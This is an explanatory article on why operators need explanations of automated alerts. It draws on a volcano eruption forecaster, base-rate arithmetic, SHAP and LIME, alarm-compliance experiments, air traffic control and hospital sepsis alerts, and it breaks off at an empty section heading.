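# Why operators need to understand automated alerts: trust, error diagnosis and scientific value

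## What is an automated alert, and what does it mean to explain one?

An automated alert is a signal from a monitoring system that an event is happening or is likely to happen soon. Hospitals use such systems to detect when patients are getting worse, volcano observatories to detect eruptions, weather services to detect dangerous storms, security operations centres to detect intruders in a computer network, and industrial plants to detect failing equipment. Software processes the data, and a person, the operator, receives the alert and must decide whether to act on it. The operator may be a nurse, a forecaster, a security analyst or a plant controller.

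The simplest alerts come from a fixed limit on one reading, such as a pulse above 130, and need little explanation. A machine-learning model instead derives its rule from past data, and the rule may combine hundreds of inputs in ways people cannot follow. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box. Many researchers hold that an alert from an opaque model is useful only if someone understands its basis, which the field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to explain. This concern predates the term XAI. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace it back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s that had an explanation component.

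### One alert, from sensor to operator

On 9 December 2019 Whakaari, a volcanic island off the North Island of New Zealand, erupted with 47 tourists and guides on it, and 22 people died. At the time, the official alert level was 2, the highest New Zealand gives a volcano that is not erupting. An expert panel had estimated an 8 to 14% chance of an eruption in the four weeks from 2 December. *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) later presented a system that issues alerts from seismic data alone, and tested it on the December eruption after leaving that eruption out of the training data.

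The data come from one seismic station about a kilometre from the vents. Software reduces the ground motion to four time series that track volcanic tremor, a continuous low-frequency shaking that volcanologists link to fluids and gas moving through rock. Each series has a new value every ten minutes. The software then computes features from the last 48 hours of these series. Features are single numbers that summarise the record, such as the highest tremor value or the strength of a four-hour cycle. During development, Dempsey and colleagues computed 706 features and used a statistical test to keep those that differed before eruptions.

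The features go into a model made of 100 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on feature values ("is peak tremor above this level?") that ends in a class, here "eruption within 48 hours" or "no eruption". Each tree was trained on a different random sample of the quiet periods, so the trees give different results. The model's score is the share of trees that end in "eruption". If the score passes a threshold of 0.8, the system issues an alert, which lasts until the score has stayed below the threshold for 48 hours. In the test on the December 2019 data, the score crossed the threshold 17 hours before the eruption and peaked at 0.94 four hours before it.

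According to Communications of the ACM's *Predicting When Volcanoes Will Blow*, a live version of the system has run since February 2020 and emails the people who monitor the volcano when the score passes the threshold. Their response is not part of the software. They might open the tremor record, check whether an earthquake has shaken the station (one up to 100 kilometres away can disturb the data), call colleagues together, advise tour operators to stay away, or wait. Dempsey and colleagues leave open who should decide when to make a warning public.

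### The four outcomes and the base rate

Divide time into windows of equal length, and each window ends in one of four ways. An alert with an event is a hit, and an event without an alert is a miss, or false negative. An alert without an event is a false alert, or false positive. The fourth outcome, no alert and no event, is a correct silence. Developers usually report the hit rate, which is the share of events that had an alert, and the false-alert rate, which is the share of uneventful windows that had one anyway. An operator with an alert on the screen needs another number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are true:

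PPV = hits / (hits + false alerts)

The two views can differ greatly. For example, a system might have a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alert rate on 10,000 windows, of which 10 contain an event.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 hits | about 500 false alerts | about 509 |
| No alert | 1 miss | about 9,490 correct silences | about 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 9 in 509, or just under 2%. It is this low because the event's base rate is low, so false alerts from 5% of the many quiet windows far outnumber true alerts from 90% of the few events. Catching all ten events would raise the PPV only to about 2%. To make half of the alerts true at the same hit rate, the developers would have to cut the false-alert rate from 5% to about 0.09%. An alert is still informative, because the chance of an event in the window is nearly eighteen times as high after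 an alert as the 0.1% chance before it.

PPV varies widely across real systems. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At Whakaari, the 0.8 threshold produced 58 alerts over nine years of past data, and five of them contained eruptions, a PPV of 8.6%. (Dempsey and colleagues call this figure the true positive rate, a term that more often means the hit rate.) Raising the threshold to 0.93 cut the alerts to 26 and raised the PPV to 15%, but missed an eruption in October 2013. The Whakaari figures come from replaying old records, and five eruptions is a small sample for calculating a percentage.

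A system with a low PPV can still be useful. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a city looking for lead hazards that exist in 5% of homes. If 30% of the homes a model picks have hazards, inspectors find six times as many hazards per visit as they would by choosing homes at random. But they also have to visit the 70% without hazards, and operators who get many false alerts may respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The hope is that an explanation would help operators tell true alerts from false ones.

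### Five things that go by the name of explanation

If the duty scientist had received the December 2019 alert and asked for an explanation, several different kinds of answer would have met the request.

| Kind of explanation | What the duty scientist might get |
|---|---|
| Raw evidence | The tremor record of the last 48 hours, with a strong burst about four hours long |
| Feature attribution | "Peak tremor added 0.47 to the score and the four-hour rhythm added 0.37" |
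| Similar past cases | "Bursts of this kind came before the eruptions of 2013" |
| Counterfactual | "With peak tremor 30% lower, the score would have stayed under 0.8: no alert" |
| Facts about the model | "Trained on four earlier eruptive periods; about one alert in twelve has contained an eruption; missed the eruption of April 2016" |

The figures for the attribution and the counterfactual are invented for illustration; the rest comes from the work of Dempsey and colleagues.

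The raw evidence is about the volcano and would be the same without the model. A volcanologist can judge it with ordinary professional knowledge. Attributions and counterfactuals describe the model's calculation, but it is easy to mistake them for explanations of the volcano. Martens and colleagues use the example of a refused loan to show that explaining why a system refused an applicant is different from explaining why the applicant is a bad credit risk. At Whakaari, a large attribution to the four-hour rhythm would explain the model's score of 0.94 but not the volcano's behaviour. Dempsey and colleagues do offer a physical explanation of the rhythm, in which rising magma charges the hot fluids beneath the vent, but they reached it by considering the pattern alongside gas measurements and sightings of lava.

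Dempsey told Communications of the ACM that the system is meant to give a running commentary on whether the volcano's behaviour is "similar or not to previous eruptions". Explaining an alert by showing similar past cases comes closest to that purpose, but with only five eruptive periods on record, there is not much to compare with.

Counterfactuals entered the field largely as a remedy for people affected by automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, examine them in light of the European Union's data protection law and say they can help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter future ones. A loan applicant who learns that another $200 of income would have secured the loan can try to earn it. An operator can't lower a volcano's tremor, but the explanation "no alert if peak tremor had been lower" is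 still useful because it shows how near the case is to the threshold and which reading to verify first.

Facts about the model are the easiest of the five to collect, because nobody has to look inside the model. They are also the same for every alert. An operator who knows that one alert in twelve contains an eruption can judge how much effort to spend on alerts in general, but can't tell from that rate whether the alert on the screen contains one.

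### How SHAP and LIME work

Most explanations of opaque models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. The two most common methods are both feature attributions, which divide a score among the inputs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the case. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far each moves the score. These amounts depend on the order of the inputs, so SHAP averages them over all the orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Whakaari score is 0.10 with nothing known, 0.40 with peak tremor alone, 0.30 with the four-hour rhythm alone,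 and 0.94 with both. If peak tremor comes first, it adds 0.30 and the rhythm adds 0.54. If the rhythm comes first, it adds 0.20 and peak tremor adds 0.64. The averages are 0.47 for peak tremor and 0.37 for the rhythm, which add up to 0.94 with the base value of 0.10.

For a model with M inputs, the share of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

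where S runs over every combination of the other inputs and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that express a score as a base value plus one term per input, only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output; an absent input must get a share of zero; and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. The proof shows how to divide a score once v is known, but not how to calculate v. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software averages over values that the hidden inputs might have taken. It often assumes that the inputs vary independently, which is plainly untrue of peak tremor and average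 tremor. The number of combinations doubles with every added input and passes a million at twenty, so for most models the software works from a sample of them.

LIME is a year older and takes another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, leave the model closed and probe it around a single case. For the Whakaari alert, LIME would make thousands of altered copies of the case, some without the four-hour rhythm, some without the peak, some without either, and run the model on each. It would then fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and count the copies that resemble the real case more heavily than the others. The weights in the sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

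$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly g imitates the opaque model f near the case x, with π marking what counts as near, and the second is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a diagnosis of flu: sneezing and headache count towards it, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can weigh the list against what she knows of the patient.

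The fit holds only near that case. If the opaque model is strongly nonlinear even there, no weighted sum will approximate it well, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME belongs to the same family as SHAP but chooses its weighting by rule of thumb, so its terms may not add up to the score. With a different weighting, the same fitting procedure yields Shapley values. With either weighting, the explanation comes from a second system, and its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the first system computed, is still disputed.

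### Models that need no second system

That dispute does not arise for an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists the types that researchers generally accept as interpretable: decision trees, sets of if-then rules, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

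A model's form alone does not make it understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can take in a linear model with hundreds of active inputs, even if every weight is shown. The Whakaari model has the same problem with its hundred decision trees. A reader could trace any one of them, but the score depends on all of them.

For comparison, Dempsey and colleagues also built an interpretable rule that issues an alert whenever two features, peak tremor and the four-hour rhythm, both exceed set limits. An operator could check it with a ruler on a printout. Over the same nine years it issued twelve alerts, half of which contained eruptions, and it missed only one eruption of seven. That record is much better than the forest of trees achieved, but the team had picked the two features by hand and tuned the limits using all seven eruptions, and they expect the rule to do very poorly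 on future data. The comparison therefore can't show whether an interpretable model would be less accurate at Whakaari. To find out, someone would have to tune the simple rule on some of the eruptions and test it on the others.

### Three arguments and three audiences

The case for explaining alerts rests on three arguments that are often made together. *Unlocking the black box*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), presents all three on a single page.

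The argument from trust is that operators will not act on alerts they cannot check, so even an accurate alert may change nothing if they cannot see the basis for it. In *From Black Box to Insight*, Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this argument about wildfire forecasting, where they say the opacity of AI models limits their use in real decisions.

One argument for explaining alerts is that explanations help diagnose errors. Every model makes mistakes, and a score alone doesn't show whether a mistake came from a faulty sensor, a flaw in the training data or an event unlike any in the record. Knowing the reasons for an alert narrows the possible causes, which helps improve the next version of the model.

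The scientific argument for explaining alerts is that a model that forecasts well has captured some regularity in nature, and scientists must be able to state that regularity before they can test it against a physical account. Otherwise, the field gains a forecast but little knowledge.

These arguments concern different people. Amarasinghe and colleagues, drawing on more than a hundred public-policy projects, sort the uses of explanation by user: developers want to find errors, regulators and managers want to decide whether to adopt the model, and people who act on individual cases want to know whether to override it this time. An operator on shift belongs to the last group and has perhaps a few minutes to assess one alert. Guidotti and colleagues note that a simple explanation is preferable to an exhaustive one when a disaster is imminent. Even a simple explanation is not yet available for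 volcanoes, according to Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) in *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*. They trained models on 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes and concluded that such models must be interpretable in real time to help observatories, which they call an outstanding problem. The argument from trust is also the most directly disputed: *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the idea that trust requires explanation first among five false assumptions in the field.

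The engineer who maintains the system has more time and an archive of hits, misses and false alerts. The scientist may not care about any single alert. At Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on Réunion Island, *Machine Learning Reveals the Seismic Signature of Eruptive Behavior* (2019) used SHAP to rank the features of a model trained to recognise eruptions, and found the tremor signal mostly between 3 and 5 hertz. This finding is about the volcano's eruptions in general, so it would have been equally useful a year later. At Whakaari, *Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption are transferable* links patterns in the tremor to a physical sequence in which a seal forms over the hot fluids and pressure builds beneath it.

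An explanation that helps one of these readers can be useless to another. Amarasinghe and colleagues observe that, in a system that flags police officers at risk of misconduct, a senior officer can use "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data". One of the strongest warning signs at Whakaari was the Fourier coefficient of tremor amplitude at a period of 40 minutes. An engineer could work with that description, but a plot of the tremor with the oscillation marked on it would help a duty scientist more.

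## Why do operators ignore alerts they cannot check?

Some operators probably ignore alerts for the reason given in the argument from trust: they cannot see the basis for the alerts and so do not believe them. Others may ignore alerts because most are false and each response takes time. Ignoring them can then be the better choice, even for an operator who likes the system. More trust would not improve that operator's decisions, but evidence about the particular alert might.

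### When ignoring every alert is rational

Suppose an operator can either act on an alert or ignore it, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the event is real, C_false the cost of acting when there is no event, and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and ignoring has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

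$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If an unnecessary response does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. An operator who knows only that an alert has gone off has no better estimate of p than the system's PPV. At a PPV of 5%, a hundred alerts contain five events, so acting on every alert does 95 units of harm and ignoring every alert does 45. The rational choice is to ignore them all, and the operator then misses five events that the system correctly detected.

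Whether an operator should act on an alert depends as much on the relative harm of a miss and an unnecessary response as on the PPV. If a miss were 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary response, instead of 9 times, the threshold would fall to 1% and the same operator should act on every alert. At Whakaari, where 5 of 58 alerts contained eruptions, acting every time is worthwhile if a missed eruption is more than about eleven times as harmful as an unnecessary response, which it surely is with people on the island. The decision is harder for a nurse who has to leave one patient to check on another. A busy operator may also work to a higher threshold than the hospital or the public would choose, because an unnecessary response takes up the operator's own time, while a miss mostly hurts a patient or a tourist.

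An operator can apply this rule without understanding the model. But if the operator knows only the PPV, the rule gives the same answer for every alert until they learn something that distinguishes one alert from another.

How far a piece of evidence moves the probability depends on how much likelier that evidence is when the alert is true than when it is false. A PPV of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 that the event is real. Evidence that is ten times likelier under a true alert multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 19, which is a probability of about 34%. Evidence that is ten times less likely under a true alert brings the odds down to 1 to 190, or about 0.5%. Suppose a quick cross-check, meaning a comparison with independent data, always gives one of those two results. It would sort 220 alerts like this:

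| Result of the cross-check | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the alert | 10 | 19 | about 34% | Act |
| Counts against the alert | 1 | 190 | about 0.5% | Ignore |
| No cross-check made | 11 | 209 | 5% | Ignore |

If an unnecessary response counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, ignoring all 220 alerts gives a total loss of 99, and acting on all of them gives 209. Acting only on the alerts that the cross-check supports gives 28, from 19 unnecessary responses and one miss. That is 71 less than ignoring everything, so cross-checking every alert is worthwhile as long as each check adds less than about a third of the loss from an unnecessary response.

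Weaker evidence can be useful too. In this example, evidence slightly more than twice as likely with a true alert as with a false one would raise the probability above 10%. But information that looks the same for true and false alerts leaves the probability at 5%, however clear or persuasive it is. An explanation can therefore help an operator choose which alerts to act on only if it tends to look different when the alert is false.

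### Alarms in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers who study alerting systems distinguish compliance (acting when the system alerts) from reliance (not acting while it is silent). The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) measured compliance and reliance in four laboratory experiments with 256 students.

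The students ran a simulated chemical plant. An automatic quality check showed a green light for each container of finished product it classified as sound and a red light, the alarm, for each it classified as faulty. Participants had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it pass, while also ordering chemicals, which required constant subtraction. The check caught 80% of the faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of the sound ones. Manzey and colleagues kept those rates fixed and varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which moved the PPV from 0.1 to 0.9. Each participant worked at a single PPV.

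In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm, but they knew how good the system was because they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and then seen its true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. Of the 35 participants who worked at a PPV of 0.5 or lower, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms. At a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9, 16 of 21 responded to almost every alarm.

Ignoring every alarm was the best available strategy at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, so it would be wrong to attribute this to misplaced distrust. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding made sense only when an alarm was more than 50% likely to be true. At a PPV of 0.1, participants who ignored every alarm were right 90% of the time, whereas responding to every alarm would have been right 10% of the time. Participants who ignored alarms also had more time for the chemical orders.

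Another 16 of the 35 responded to some alarms and ignored others, in proportions that roughly followed the PPV but mostly exceeded it. Psychologists call this probability matching. It is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. At a PPV of 0.3, someone who responds to a random 30% of alarms is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores them all. The remaining three participants responded to nearly every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many people are reluctant to do nothing while an alarm is on, even when they know it is probably false.

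The second experiment, with 80 participants, added a cross-check. With a few clicks, participants could open an image of the heat inside the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, and at the two lowest PPVs only two participants ignored more than half. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7, and at a PPV of 0.1 participants made the right decision on 98% of alarms.

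Checking alarms reduced participants' output in the other task. At PPVs of 0.5 and below, the average number of orders fell from 74.67 in the first experiment to 60.51 in the second, a drop of 19%. The scoring rules allow a rough estimate of whether checking still raised the total score. Losing fourteen orders meant losing 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1, each run of 100 containers included only about four true alarms, and catching them instead of ignoring them was worth 16 points, so checking everything probably lowered the total slightly. At a PPV of 0.5, a run included about 26 true alarms, worth more than 100 points. The estimate compares different groups of participants, so it can't settle the close case at 0.1, but the gain at 0.5 is too large to be in doubt.

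Manzey and colleagues had expected participants to check less when the PPV was very high or very low, because they could already be fairly sure whether an alarm was true. At a PPV of 0.9, participants did check less and most often complied straight away, which carried a 10% risk of error. Ignoring an alarm at a PPV of 0.1 carried the same risk, yet participants still checked almost every alarm. The scoring penalised misses and false alarms equally, so participants seem to have applied their own view that a miss is worse, perhaps because they were imagining a chemical plant. Another explanation Manzey and colleagues consider is a general bias towards doing what an automated aid suggests.

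The third and fourth experiments, with 60 participants each, made checking less attractive in two ways. One was to add another reading to the cross-check, which then took about 14 seconds. Participants checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of the alarms. The other was to keep the original eight-second check but add a task, opening and closing valves in a set order. This had a greater effect. Participants at a PPV of 0.1 now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5, checking remained the most common response. Operators with a lot of other work may therefore skip even a short check, and an explanation also takes time to read.

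These experiments are good evidence that operators respond to more alerts when they can check them, but much weaker evidence that explaining a model would have the same effect. The heat image was raw data about the container and was always right, so one look removed all doubt. A feature attribution only describes the score, so if a faulty sensor raised the score, the attribution will accurately show how much the faulty reading contributed. It might prompt a duty scientist to open one sensor's record or ask whether an earthquake has just shaken the station, but the scientist would still have to do the checking. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much doubt a cross-check has to remove before operators behave as their participants did. Their participants also responded to an alarm with a couple of clicks, whereas responding in a real plant can take a good deal of work.

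When operators cannot check an alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend measures other than explaining it. If a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm, they would require operators to respond every time, as airline pilots must when their collision-avoidance system sounds. They also suggest likelihood alarms, which show how probable the event is instead of only red or green. Such an alarm has several PPVs instead of one, which gives operators a reason to treat some alerts differently from others. The score at Whakaari could work this way, since alerts were true more often at the higher of its two thresholds.

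### False alerts and silence

False alerts can also do harm while the system is silent. If compliance with alerts were independent of reliance on silence, false alerts would only make operators slower to respond to alerts, and misses would only make them more watchful between alerts. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for failures on a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group had an automated aid that gave 32 false alarms over 80 trials but never missed a failure, so these students could have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet even on trials where it stayed silent, they tracked the target less accurately than the group with a perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They were also worse at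 telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid.

Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. Their participants relied most on the green light in the condition with the most false alarms. But that condition also had the fewest misses, because the small share of faulty containers caused both, and Manzey and colleagues say they did not design the experiments to separate the two influences. The displays may account for part of the disagreement. The students with the joystick could always see the gauge, though it was hard to read, whereas the plant's raw data were either unavailable or took about eight seconds to call up and check. If so, keeping the data in view has a drawback, because operators will keep looking at them when there is no alert.

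### Trust after visible errors

Participants in the plant experiments knew the PPV exactly. Many operators have only an impression of it from the alerts they remember, so their trust in the system matters. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier research, treats trust as an attitude that guides, but does not fully determine, how far people rely on automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People with too much trust follow the system when they should not (misuse), and people with too little neglect a system that would have helped them (disuse). Calibrated trust requires an accurate view of the system's average record, and it also has to rise and fall with how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

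In experiments reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students judged whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

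This finding supports the argument from trust up to a point. People do give up on good systems after seeing them fail, and an explanation can prevent that. But a general reason why an aid might err applies equally to every picture, so it may make the errors less alarming without helping anyone identify which answers are wrong. In terms of the decision rule, the explanation raised the students' estimate of p without changing p itself. This corrected the judgment of students who had underrated a good aid but led those with a poor aid into a new mistake, and students could not tell from the explanation which kind of aid they had.

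Trust also depends on when the operator sees the system's answer. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) compares earlier experiments that used the same kind of pictures, each shown for about three quarters of a second. In one experiment, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They were wrong 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so they were more likely to follow a bad answer than to reject a good one. This held whether the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

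In other experiments, the students gave their own answers before seeing the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or the aid's on ten random pictures. Even among students who had just learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own. Nearly a quarter of the students who gave reasons for such choices wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

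These students had accurate figures on the aid's performance and ignored them, while many participants in the plant followed such figures closely. One difference is that the students had their own judgements to compare with the aid's, and participants in the first plant experiment had none. Operators usually have some view of their own, as a forecaster does after looking at the sky and the radar, or a nurse after seeing the patient. Whether they underuse or overuse an alert may depend partly on whether they form that view before or after it arrives.

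### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

A fair test of the cry-wolf effect needs professionals who deal with false alerts every day, because laboratory participants have little at stake. Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software projects that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar tracks around 495 such alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% by centre. If false alerts had taught controllers to ignore alerts, controllers at centres with higher false-alert rates should have responded to true alerts more slowly or less often.

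Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, and responses were no slower. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals (497 alerts, 47% of them false) but reaches the same conclusion. It also reports that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

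Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. In an earlier report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. At the centres that handle traffic between airports, 62% of the alerts got no response at all. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for letting aircraft get too close, so the low response rate alone does not show a severe cry-wolf effect.

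Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87% of the conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, in which the software applied its rule correctly but gave the controller no useful information. PPV does not capture this problem, because an alert can be true but useless if the operator has already dealt with the event. Explaining the basis for such an alert would only give the operator more to read. Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless warn that so many nuisance alerts could dull controllers' responses to genuine ones. The FAA had requested the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

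The most obvious difference from the first plant experiment is that controllers have their own view of the traffic. They watch the aircraft on radar before, during and after the alert, so they have largely done the cross-check by the time it sounds. One detail in the journal article fits this account. When the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers tended to leave detection to the alerting system (higher reliance) but responded less readily when it alerted them (lower compliance). These were the conflicts in which they would have found it hardest to confirm the alert for themselves.

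Other differences may have contributed to this result, and a field study cannot separate their effects. More than half of the alerts were true, a much higher share than in many hospital or security systems. In an earlier laboratory study by Getty and colleagues (1995), which Manzey and colleagues review, participants responded quickly at PPVs of 0.39 and above and slowed down markedly at 0.25. A missed conflict can end in a collision, so controllers would have reason to act even at a low PPV. They were also trained professionals, and FAA rules require them to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action".

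The controllers' behavior is also poor evidence that operators will comply with opaque alerts. A conflict alert goes off when two projected flight paths come too close together, a rule any controller can understand. The study shows that false alerts need not produce a cry-wolf effect among people who know what an alert means and can see the situation for themselves. It does not show how the same controllers would respond to a machine-learning model's score based on data not shown on their screens.

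False-alert rates in air traffic control can be far higher than Wickens and colleagues found. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports on 11 months of conflict alerts in the upper airspace of West Africa, where expert reviewers classed 313 of 315 as false. At that rate, responding to every alert is worthwhile only if a missed conflict does more than about 157 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. A collision would easily meet that condition, so the decision rule still favours responding. But the paper warns that if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard system alerts in general. The cry-wolf effect could then spread to much more reliable alerts.

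## What do operators say they need before they act on an alert?

Air traffic controllers can confirm a conflict alert on their own radar screens. A nurse warned that a patient may deteriorate in the next few hours often has less evidence to check the warning against, because the patient may still look well. Researchers have asked nurses, doctors, weather forecasters and security analysts what would persuade them to act on such warnings. If the argument from trust is right, they should rank the model's reasons highly.

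Most of this research comes from hospitals, and much of it concerns sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that damages the organs and is often fatal. Its early signs overlap with those of other conditions, so hospitals have tried many kinds of automated alert. Several studies compare nurses with "providers", meaning doctors and other clinicians who can prescribe treatment.

### Alerts that tell clinicians little

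Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed clinicians about a system that predicts severe sepsis and septic shock. Only 30% of nurses and 9% of providers said the alert had changed how they managed the patient. At six hours, 42% of nurses and 16% of providers found it helpful. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the survey ran for six weeks, five months after the alerts went live, so the clinicians were judging a system already in use.

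The abstract also reports that the system did very well in validation. Its positive likelihood ratio was 13, meaning that an alert was 13 times as likely for a patient with severe sepsis as for one without it. Even so, if 2% of patients develop severe sepsis (an invented figure), nearly four in five alerts would be false.

The ratio of 13 also applies only if the person receiving the alert knows nothing else about the patient. A doctor who has already noticed the fever and falling blood pressure has used some of the evidence behind the alert, so the alert should change their estimate less. This might be one reason providers found the system less helpful than nurses did, although we can't tell from the survey figures alone.

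*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) surveyed trainee doctors whose hospital system had a sepsis alert and an accompanying "advisor" tool. Of 80 respondents, 42 found both unhelpful and 13 found both helpful. Among the 67 who found at least one unhelpful, 75% said the tools often flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, 69% said the alert was redundant because septic patients already had the right orders in place, and 67% said there were too many alerts. The redundant alerts resemble the nuisance alerts in air traffic control, and explaining either kind would help little.

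### Sepsis Watch: a question the nurses could not answer

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a deep-learning model called Sepsis Watch estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. It shows the result as a coloured card, without an explanation. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the cards remotely, reads the records of high-risk patients and phones the emergency doctor in charge. Each alert therefore has two operators, the nurse and the doctor, and the doctor hears about it only from the nurse.

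Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the system came into use. Some doctors said they needed to know why and how the model had reached its prediction. When a patient did not look septic, they would ask the nurse on the phone why the patient was high-risk, and the nurses did not know. This is good evidence for the argument from trust, because the doctors were asking about real patients rather than answering a researcher's question about explanations in general.

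When nurses didn't have the model's reasons, some gave their own. One nurse described starting a call to the doctor by mentioning the patient's cough and the tests and antibiotics already ordered, to show that they had read the record. These facts might have had little to do with the model's score, but the doctor could use ordinary medical knowledge to judge them as evidence about the patient.

Doctors also formed theories about how the model worked from its behaviour. One was convinced that it gave great weight to blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood, because a call seemed to come an hour after every order for one. If so, the alert partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion of an infection. A reliable account of the model's inputs could establish whether the theory was right, which an interview can't, and would help the developers as well as the doctor.

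The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the doctors did, and the two groups had seen different parts of its record. The implementation team gave the nurses data on its success, and some nurses later met patients in intensive care whom the system had flagged. The doctors noticed its errors. One recalled at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call, and several false alerts for lung disease. Several doctors asked for feedback on cases that they had missed and the system had caught, which would give them a track record based on individual patients they could remember. Three of the eight nurses had also helped to develop the system, compared with one of the seven doctors, which may account for some of the difference in trust.

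### Trust without understanding the model

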